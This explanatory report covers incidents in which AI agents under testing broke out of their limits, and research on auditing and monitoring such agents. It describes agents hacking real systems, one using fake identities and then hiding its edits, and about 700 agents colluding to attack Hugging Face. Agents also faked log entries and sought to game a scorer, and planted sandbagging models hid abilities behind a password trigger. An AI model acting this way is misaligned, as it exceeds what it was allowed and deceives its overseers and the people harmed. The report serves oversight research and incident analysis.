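- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
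- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Without the written reasoning, investigators would have known what each model did but would have had to guess whether it thought the target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and suggests that newer models may respond better. It acknowledges that three models in three different situations are too few to establish a trend. It was also judging its own products, though it said it was discussing with METR an independent review that would include access to all the logs.

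The evidence had been in the logs for up to three months. In that time, Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and opened a database with several hundred rows of real data, and a malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. The review allowed Anthropic to warn the organisations, but it came too late to prevent any of this. Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner by reading the logs more thoroughly or monitoring the tests as they ran. It has since promised to monitor test logs more continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously.

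When one company's disclosure prompts a search, that search can also lead others to look. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that OpenAI soon disclosed a similar case, in which Irregular had accidentally given some of OpenAI's models internet access and the models had hacked a real target.

### One alarm and 19 actions

AISI detected its own incident through a security alert, not through a monitor reading the agents' logs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff running the test began reading the agent's log within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and they shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert.

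The alarm had picked up one symptom in one run. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the same exercise, across seven models, using automatic scanning followed by expert reading. It found 19 actions outside the limits of the test in ten runs, the first on 25 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

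The table is a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left on the internet. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

In the most serious case, the agent created several fake identities to persuade the open-source project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused harm.

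The logs contained evidence of several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. This isn't a full explanation, because agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent knew its actions were real. *Obsolete* reports that the agent carried on after writing in its reasoning that "the consequences are genuine" because it was using the real GitHub.

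Part of that agent's reasoning is missing from the record, apparently because of a safety measure. A second AI model was supposed to summarise the reasoning for the log, but according to Obsolete, that model refused at one point because the text described deceiving people and evading detection. A reader can tell from the summary that something was wrong, but a scanner looking for deception might mistake the refusal for the agent's own.

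AISI has since decided to restrict internet access in these tests, check that tasks are solvable and add live monitoring that can block actions. It is also auditing past tests for similar behaviour. *Obsolete* asks why AISI was still running such a test without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI acknowledges that it did not revise its view of the risk quickly enough as models improved.

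### How outside researchers read the Hugging Face logs

The Hugging Face attack left far more material than either of these cases. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. About 1,200 agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate through an internal store of software packages. From 8 to 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

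OpenAI gave METR's team 1.2 million entries from this improvised message board, most of them fragments of files, and eventually about 1,300 agent logs with unedited reasoning. Most of the logs seemed to be missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some appeared to end early, but many were still several million tokens long. If each log were only one million tokens long, a person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all.

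The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. They first had to get OpenAI to switch off the filters that stopped the model from working with material about hacking. The analysis then went roughly as follows:

1. Sol searched every part of every log for one behaviour at a time, such as trying to warn a human. For each relevant entry, it explained what was happening and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The team made twelve such searches of the full set.
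2. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to the logs for context and wrote reports.
3. The researchers read selected passages and checked some of the claims.

The reports came to well over 1,000 pages, and the researchers say that in practice they often had to rely on them. The researchers found several errors in the reports, some only after a long time. One AI agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of logs. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

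METR's team saw no specific sign that Sol had deliberately misled them, but they could not rule it out, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol. They expect a competent person with enough time would have made few of these mistakes, but no group of people could have covered the material in six days.

### What the missing logs would have hidden

The researchers made three visits to OpenAI, and their conclusions changed as they received more logs.

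| Visit | Agent logs available | What the team could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How agents reasoned about ethics, and the main kinds of message they sent |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Which agents wrote which messages, how the joint projects developed, and that some agents had faked entries in their logs |

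OpenAI had selected the first 285 logs by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR's team picked random messages from the board and searched the logs for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger scale and concluded that the 285 logs covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied every log that a simple search could connect to the message board. This time the team found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages, and believed another six came from agents in the set.

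Few reviews can measure the completeness of their logs this way, because it requires a second record of the same events. This method also measures only whether the logs are there, and a scanner can still miss what is in them.

Some agents had learned to fake log entries, making a log show a different command or result from the real one. The team's first search for deception missed this. A later search for tampering found at least 96 logs with faked entries, about 7% of the total, but still missed a case the researchers knew about. All the fakes they saw were small, obvious tests, and a more skilful fake would be harder to find. Reviewers normally treat tool results as the most reliable part of a log, but in these logs the tool results also needed checking.

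From the logs, METR's team also concluded that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The Decoder had reported in July that they did it to steal solutions to the test. Many agents knew their task was impossible and were looking for a way to get a false solution accepted. They believed the scorer would read their logs to check how they had found the answer, but as far as METR's team understands, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

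The agents' written reasoning showed that they often knew the attack was outside their task. Some raised ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. A search of all the logs found between three and six examples of agents that thought of alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to.

OpenAI limited the investigation. It chose the dates, and the seven questions it agreed on with METR didn't cover how well its safeguards had worked or how training had produced the behaviour. The main model involved was no longer available for experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge taking care not to discourage other companies from inviting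 outside investigators. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

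## Do specialised auditing models work better than general ones?

Specialised models are much cheaper than general ones for checking large amounts of material for one known problem, and can be nearly as accurate. For open-ended investigations, researchers have had their best results by giving general models well-designed tools, though these models still miss many hidden flaws. The two approaches overlap because most specialised auditors are adapted general models.

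### Four kinds of auditor

An auditing model is an AI model trained or equipped specifically to examine other models or their logs. There are four main ways to make one.

| Kind | How developers make it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Train a language model to point out faults in another model's work | Work with known faults, and people's ratings of the criticisms |
| Equipped investigator | Give a general model tools and instructions | Access to the audited model, and flawed models to practise on |
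| Activation classifier | Fit a small classifier to the audited model's activations | Examples labelled harmful or harmless |
| Self-reporter | Train a model to disclose its own misbehaviour | Cases in which the trainers know what the model did |

The log scanners that Dubois and colleagues describe are a simple form of equipped investigator, because each is a general model given a carefully written question.

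### A critic trained on planted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024, was an early critic based on GPT-4. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* how they trained it to review code written by ChatGPT:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
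2. The contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. This was easier than ranking critiques of ordinary code, because they knew what a good critique should mention.
3. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning rewarded the critic for critiques that this model scored highly.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. Many of ChatGPT's answers had no serious bug to find, and contractors often disagreed about critiques when nobody had told them what was wrong.

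CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors, whom OpenAI normally used, had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each review. The researchers thought some people could surely do better. Raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made.

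CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did, though less often than ordinary ChatGPT. Longer critiques contained more real bugs but also more false claims. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and listed fewer nonexistent bugs, though still more than reviews by people alone.

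OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without the critic's help, second reviewers lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic was therefore useful for work it hadn't trained on, although the two figures aren't quite comparable because the first covers only answers that the critic had singled out.

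These results all come from tests on short pieces of code. McAleese and colleagues said that their tests didn't represent the agents they expected in the future, and that bugs spread across many parts of a program might be harder to find or explain.

### Investigators that look for a hidden goal

A critic reviews one piece of work at a time, but an auditor looking for a hidden tendency in a model has to decide what to ask it and follow up on the answers. Researchers test this skill with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it.

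In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to keep this goal secret. Three of the four human teams that audited the model discovered the goal. But people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors, so Anthropic built AI agents that could repeat it many times.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, reports on three auditing agents. One of them, the investigator, could talk to the model it was auditing, search its training data and examine its activations. It found the model's hidden goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

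If ten independent investigators each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Combining their findings is harder than this figure suggests, because somebody still has to recognise which of the ten reports is right.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to read many conversations that were only possibly concerning.

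Anthropic used the hidden-goal game both to develop the investigator and to test it, so the 42% may be too optimistic for other models.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model that sandbags, or does badly on purpose, could hide a dangerous ability from its testers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game about this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prepared five models. Two imitated a much weaker model's answers on some tests unless the input contained a hidden password. For one of these, the password was a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of four. The other three were harmless, but two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the third was a small model padded to look larger.

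A second team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers. It read logs with the help of Docent and AI agents, tried different prompts and used linear probes to look for deception in the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It gave each harmless model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging, and the only model it judged fit for release was a sandbagger.

One question shows why reading the logs failed. It lists several objects, including five trombones, and asks how many are musical instruments. The sandbagger correctly answered 11 when given the password, but without it counted the five trombones as one instrument and answered 8. The weaker model it had learned to imitate made the same kind of mistake, so the log looked like evidence of genuine inability.

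The probes pointed to deception in this model, but the double negatives also triggered them. The team couldn't tell which signals to trust and largely ignored them.

The team then had another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models. Training on one correct answer from a test restored the sandbaggers' full ability on that test, which exposed the sandbagger the team had previously trusted. But harmless models sometimes improved too, and the team ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles where the other sandbagger was underperforming. The team ended with two of five correct.

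UK AISI counts ten detection methods in the study, including some that researchers tried only after the game, and none was reliable. Taylor, Black and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether the model was sandbagging.

### Fifty-six flawed models

A single game may suit one kind of tool, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours across 56 versions of an open model. One behaviour was writing programs that worked only on the test cases, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method.

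The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model. It could chat with each target, use one additional tool and make ten guesses at the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model has the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
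| Results of a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use techniques that the investigator could also apply by itself, but when left to do so, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs where it was able to make the target continue a text, it never tried. The second model helped by automatically producing varied inputs.

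Relevant evidence didn't guarantee success either. With the model that wrote programs for the test cases, one tool detected activity related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. When the investigator received the results of a separate audit, it asked the target about a third as many questions of its own and often pursued ideas from the audit that led nowhere. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it the tool-to-agent gap.

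How a model acquired its flaw mattered as much as which tool investigators used. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the model had learned its flaw from documents and was weakly trained not to confess. They succeeded in 22.2% when the model had learned it from conversations and was strongly trained not to confess, and in that group no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools for reading activations helped with the easiest group, although Anthropic had found them essential in its hidden-goal game.

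AuditBench also doesn't test for false accusations, which ruined the AISI team's results. Every model in it has a planted flaw, and the investigator isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A real auditor who made ten accusations against every model would soon lose people's trust.

### Small classifiers inside the model

An activation classifier does one narrow job. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's classifiers for recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. The classifiers read the activations from one of Gemini's middle layers. Google DeepMind trained them on attack prompts that security experts had labelled and on many harmless prompts, including legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

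The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, so a 50-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up one part in 18,000 of the average. Using the highest token score instead finds the request, but one odd token can then cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues compromised by calculating a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and using the highest.

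They compared this probe with general Gemini models that were given the text and told to look for attacks. The overall error in the first column weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Overall error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when built up over several messages | Attacks missed when disguised in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
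| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 13% | 21% | 34% |
| Chosen probe | 2.6% | 3% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.7% | 55% | 27% | 42% |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.2% | 99% | 63% | 48% |

The chosen probe did nearly as well as the larger general models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed to answer. It did worst on attacks that take more interpretation to recognise. Anthropic had found a similar saving in earlier research, with linear probes that did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

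The saving applies only while the model is running, because logs don't normally store activations.

### A cheap check first, an expensive one when needed

A cascade uses a cheap classifier to screen everything and sends only part of the material to a more expensive model. If the first check costs *c₁* per item, the second costs *c₂*, and the first passes on a share *e*, the average cost per item is

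*c₁* + *e* × *c₂*

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for a system that stops Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In an early version, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. If the second classifier's compute per exchange is set at 1, the system's average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that, so reducing the second's compute would have saved little.

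In *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic replaced the first classifier with a linear probe and used a probe together with a separate classifier for the second check. The finished system used an eighth as much computing as the early version and a fortieth as much as running a single large classifier on everything. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for a previous generation. Anthropic reports that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude.

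In a cascade like Anthropic's, the second check runs only on cases the first one flags. If the first catches 95% of bad cases and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. DeepMind's version uses the probe's verdict when a case is clearly good or clearly bad, and sends only doubtful cases to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that this combination made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

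DeepMind and Anthropic use these systems to catch users who ask for something harmful. A company would need different training examples to catch an agent that edits tests or lies about its results. The evidence that probes can reliably catch such an agent is much weaker, as AISI's game showed.

### Training a model to report on itself

A developer could also train a model to disclose what it has done. The trainers give it tasks where they can check whether it cheated, ask it for a report afterwards and reward accurate reports. This needs no second model, and the audited model may have information about its own behaviour that an outside auditor would struggle to find.

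The models in AuditBench support part of this idea. They often confessed to their planted behaviours when asked, until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. This training was fairly brief but made confessions far less common, so a developer can't assume that a model's willingness to confess will last. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to make the models more honest by changing their activations, but the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time.

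In AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues describe most training of this kind as early-stage. Many of the experts they interviewed thought that, with enough work, it could become a central part of oversight as written reasoning becomes less informative. The experts disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use, since a model might learn to be honest only when it recognises that it is being trained. A model also can't report a tendency it isn't aware of, and Jordan Taylor says such cases are usually much harder to catch.

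### Can more computing replace special training?

McAleese and colleagues estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much compute in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT. This is a rough extrapolation about a larger model. Another option is to let the same model work longer on each case.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues had a weaker model monitor a stronger agent. The monitor became more accurate when it reasoned for longer, especially if it could also read the agent's chain of thought. The experiment didn't include a specially trained monitor, so it doesn't show whether money is better spent on training one or on letting a general model reason for longer.

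In a more direct comparison, OpenAI had CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each generate 28 versions of a critique, then used a scoring model to choose each one's best. This made ChatGPT's critiques more thorough, but they still contained too many false claims to match CriticGPT's. The scoring model was trained on the contractors' rankings, so even ChatGPT had some help from specialised training.

More compute can help an auditor make better use of the evidence, as it did when Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel. It helps less when there is little evidence to find. If an agent's reasoning no longer mentions what the agent is hiding, having a monitor read that reasoning more carefully may reveal nothing more.

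### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Nearly all these success rates come from planted flaws, because researchers need to know the right answer to score an auditor. CriticGPT is one of the few auditors tested on both planted and natural flaws, and its advantage over people was smaller on the natural ones (63%, against more than 80% on planted ones). But a person had already caught each of the natural bugs once, so they were probably easier for people than the average bug. The planted bugs were also harder to spot and more serious than the natural ones.

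Flaws planted for auditing games may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its activations. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. But AISI's sandbaggers may have been harder to detect than natural ones, because they had learned to underperform directly and didn't need to reason about it. A model that decided to sandbag might write down its plan. AISI's models may also have been easier to restore to full ability than a model that resists for reasons of its own.

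Auditing agents have found some behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic used its agents on Claude 4 before release, and one discovered that conversations tended to drift towards what the company calls "spiritual bliss". But nobody can calculate a success rate from such discoveries without knowing what else there was to find.

### When specialisation pays

Cost is the strongest argument for specialised models. They should also be more consistent, because a trained probe always gives the same activations the same score, while a general model may judge the same log differently on a second reading. But a probe must be retrained whenever the audited model changes. Its performance also depends on chance during training, so Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best.

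Specialised auditors are less independent than they may seem. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT model it reviewed started from the same trained network, so they may have missed the same errors. A probe relies on the audited model's activations, and earlier research cited by Taylor, Black and colleagues shows that a model can learn to evade such detectors if its training rewards evasion. An auditor from another company would be more independent, whether or not it was specialised.

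General models understand a wider range of work and improve with each release, so a critic built on an old model will eventually fall behind. But a newer or larger model isn't always a better monitor. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks than the cheaper Flash. In OpenAI's experiments, special training helped critics of every size, which suggests that developers could gain by repeating it on each new model, if they can afford the data.

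Whether a specialised model is worth training often depends on the number of logs. At $2 per million tokens, a general model reads a 300,000-token log for 60 cents. Using a nearly free classifier to send it only a tenth of the logs would save an average of 54 cents per log. A company that spent $20,000 labelling examples and training the classifier would recover the money after about 37,000 logs. OpenAI, with tens of millions of coding runs in five months, would pass that number within hours. A team investigating one incident would probably do better with a general model, especially if the team doesn't yet know what it is looking for.

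## How much human review is still needed, and can people do it well?

Automatic checks can narrow many thousands of logs to a few dozen that people have to judge. People also need to read some of the remaining logs to estimate what the checks missed. In experiments so far, people have often done this kind of work badly, even with plenty of time and help from AI.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 logs a day, and 10 of them are bad. (All the numbers here are invented.) A monitor with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% reads every log. On an average day it catches 9.5 of the bad logs, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real, even though it classifies about 99% of logs correctly.

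The calculation is easier with odds, here the number of bad logs for each harmless one. A check changes the odds among the logs it flags as follows:

odds after the check = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

The odds that a log is bad start at about 0.0001. An alarm from the monitor multiplies them by 0.95/0.01 = 95, which gives one real alarm for every 105 false ones. Suppose a second check reads only the flagged logs, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, a second flag multiplies the odds by another 45, to about 0.43. About 20 false alarms and 8.55 real ones then remain each day, so 30% of the alarms are real. However, the second check also clears roughly one bad log a day that the monitor had flagged.

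### When two checks make the same mistakes

The two checks probably don't make mistakes independently. If an engineer authorizes an agent to break into a test system, for example, the log may look suspicious to both. The second check might wrongly flag 2% of all harmless logs but 30% of the harmless logs that the monitor has already flagged. In that case, 300 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real.

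Mistakes that both checks would make don't let more bad logs through here, because the second check never sees a log that the monitor passed. They would matter if the second check read every log as a backup and either check could raise an alarm. If the two checks' errors were independent, both would miss a bad log only about once in 20 days. If the second check missed everything the monitor missed, a bad log would get through every two days, as often as with the monitor alone.

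The last column of the table assumes that a person needs 20 minutes per alarm.

| Arrangement | Bad logs caught (of 10) | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 336 |
| Second check on flagged logs, independent errors | 8.55 | 20 | 30% | 10 |
| Second check on flagged logs, many shared false alarms | 8.55 | 300 | 3% | 103 |
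| Either check can raise an alarm, independent errors | 9.95 | 2,980 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| Either check can raise an alarm, all the monitor's misses shared | 9.5 | 2,980 | 0.3% | 1,000 |

There is evidence that AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

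Exam questions are very different from logs, so these figures can't replace the invented 30%. But they suggest that a second monitor from another company adds less protection than it appears to, and that better models may not solve the problem.

### How many reviewers does this take?

If a reviewer can read attentively for six hours a day, the company would need 56 reviewers with the monitor alone. A second check would reduce that to two if its false alarms were independent of the monitor's, or to 17 or 18 if the two shared many false alarms.

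Real searches can flag far more logs than people could read. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the first stage of one search at Anthropic flagged 9.2 million logs for closer review. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take about three million hours, or a year's work for some 1,500 people. Anthropic used its own models and interpretability tools for much of the work, and still took until August to find an incident from January.

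How much review an AI system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. One possible reason is that the second system better indicated which answers were doubtful.

### Estimating what the monitor missed

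To estimate how many bad logs go unflagged, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged logs. If they read *n* logs and find *k* bad ones, *k*/*n* estimates the share of unflagged logs that are bad. If they find none, the share is probably below 3/*n*. If a share *p* were bad, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*.

In the example, reading 300 unflagged logs would take 100 hours. If all 300 were harmless, up to 1% of the rest, or 1,000 logs a day, could still be bad. To show that the checks miss fewer than ten a day, reviewers would have to read 30,000 logs without finding a bad one. At 100 hours a week this would take almost two years, and the company would probably have changed its models by then. A small random sample can show that a monitor misses a common problem, but it can't measure how often the monitor misses a rare one.

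Reviewers are more likely to find bad logs if they read more of the doubtful ones. The second check in the example dismisses about 980 of the monitor's alarms each day, and those logs include about two thirds of the bad ones that the company misses. Someone who read 100 of these dismissed alarms a day would find a bad log about every ten days. Reviewers also need to read some logs chosen fully at random, because the other missed bad logs are among the 99,000 that the monitor passed.

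These estimates also depend on reviewers recognising every bad log they read. If they notice only half, the true number of bad logs is twice the estimate.

A company can also test the whole process by planting logs that it knows to be bad and counting how many a person eventually reports. If the monitor catches 95% of planted logs, a later filter keeps 80% of those and reviewers recognise 60% of the ones that reach them, the process catches 46%. Publishing only the monitor's 95% would make the process look about twice as good as it is. But planted logs contain only the misbehaviour that somebody thought of, and a monitor's measured miss rate depends strongly on how demanding the test is.

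IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's internal monitor flagged every interaction that its employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is reassuring about problems that users notice, but it is weak evidence about subtle ones, which employees may miss too.

Companies sometimes have people review only a sample of the conversations an AI flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search in which a Claude model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from contractors whose job was to test the model with harmful requests, and 62 came from neither group. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the contractors' tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged tests, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have involved misuse. Anthropic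 had other reasons to think the risk was low, such as that most conversations were short.

### Code is growing faster than people can review it

The best evidence on whether human review keeps up comes from software companies. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can read before it is merged into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

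The company eventually reached the target. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were still reviewing more code than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 at the end, so these shares imply that the number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, while the number without one rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approvals without comment roughly doubled. Such an approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but He and colleagues could not tell.

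Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it, so its experience may not be typical.

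Research on public code suggests a similar pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research and development, people left fewer comments per thousand lines as AI use increased, even on changes with no trace of AI.

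Careful review of AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds didn't change, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging.

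### Automation bias and declining attention

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Much of the evidence comes from other fields, including medicine. The effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though they had the information to notice the problem.

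A reviewer who reads a monitor's verdict before the log is in a similar position. If the monitor labels a log harmless, the reviewer may discount signs that it isn't. When false alarms are common, the reviewer may also be tempted to dismiss alarms without reading the logs. In the example with only one check, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm this way would be right 99% of the time.

People also become less attentive when they spend a long time watching for something rare. Norman Mackworth began studying this during the Second World War to find out why operators missed faint signs of submarines towards the end of a shift, according to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023). In his best-known experiment, people watched a clock hand and responded when it occasionally jumped. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) notes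 that performance on many such tasks falls substantially within 30 to 60 minutes, but warns that the tasks are often dull and undemanding, so the results may not apply to office work.

People checking agents seem to tire in a similar way to people watching a clock. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But reading logs is harder than watching a clock, so attention may not decline at the same rate.

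### Experiments with people who check agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, 12 employees of a technology company supervised tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Of the 31 attempts that finished without technical trouble, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one case, the log listed three items added to an order and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

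The researchers then tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They did best with a summary that set out the task's requirements, much like a checklist.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface were. A checklist may save time without making verdicts more reliable, though 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy.

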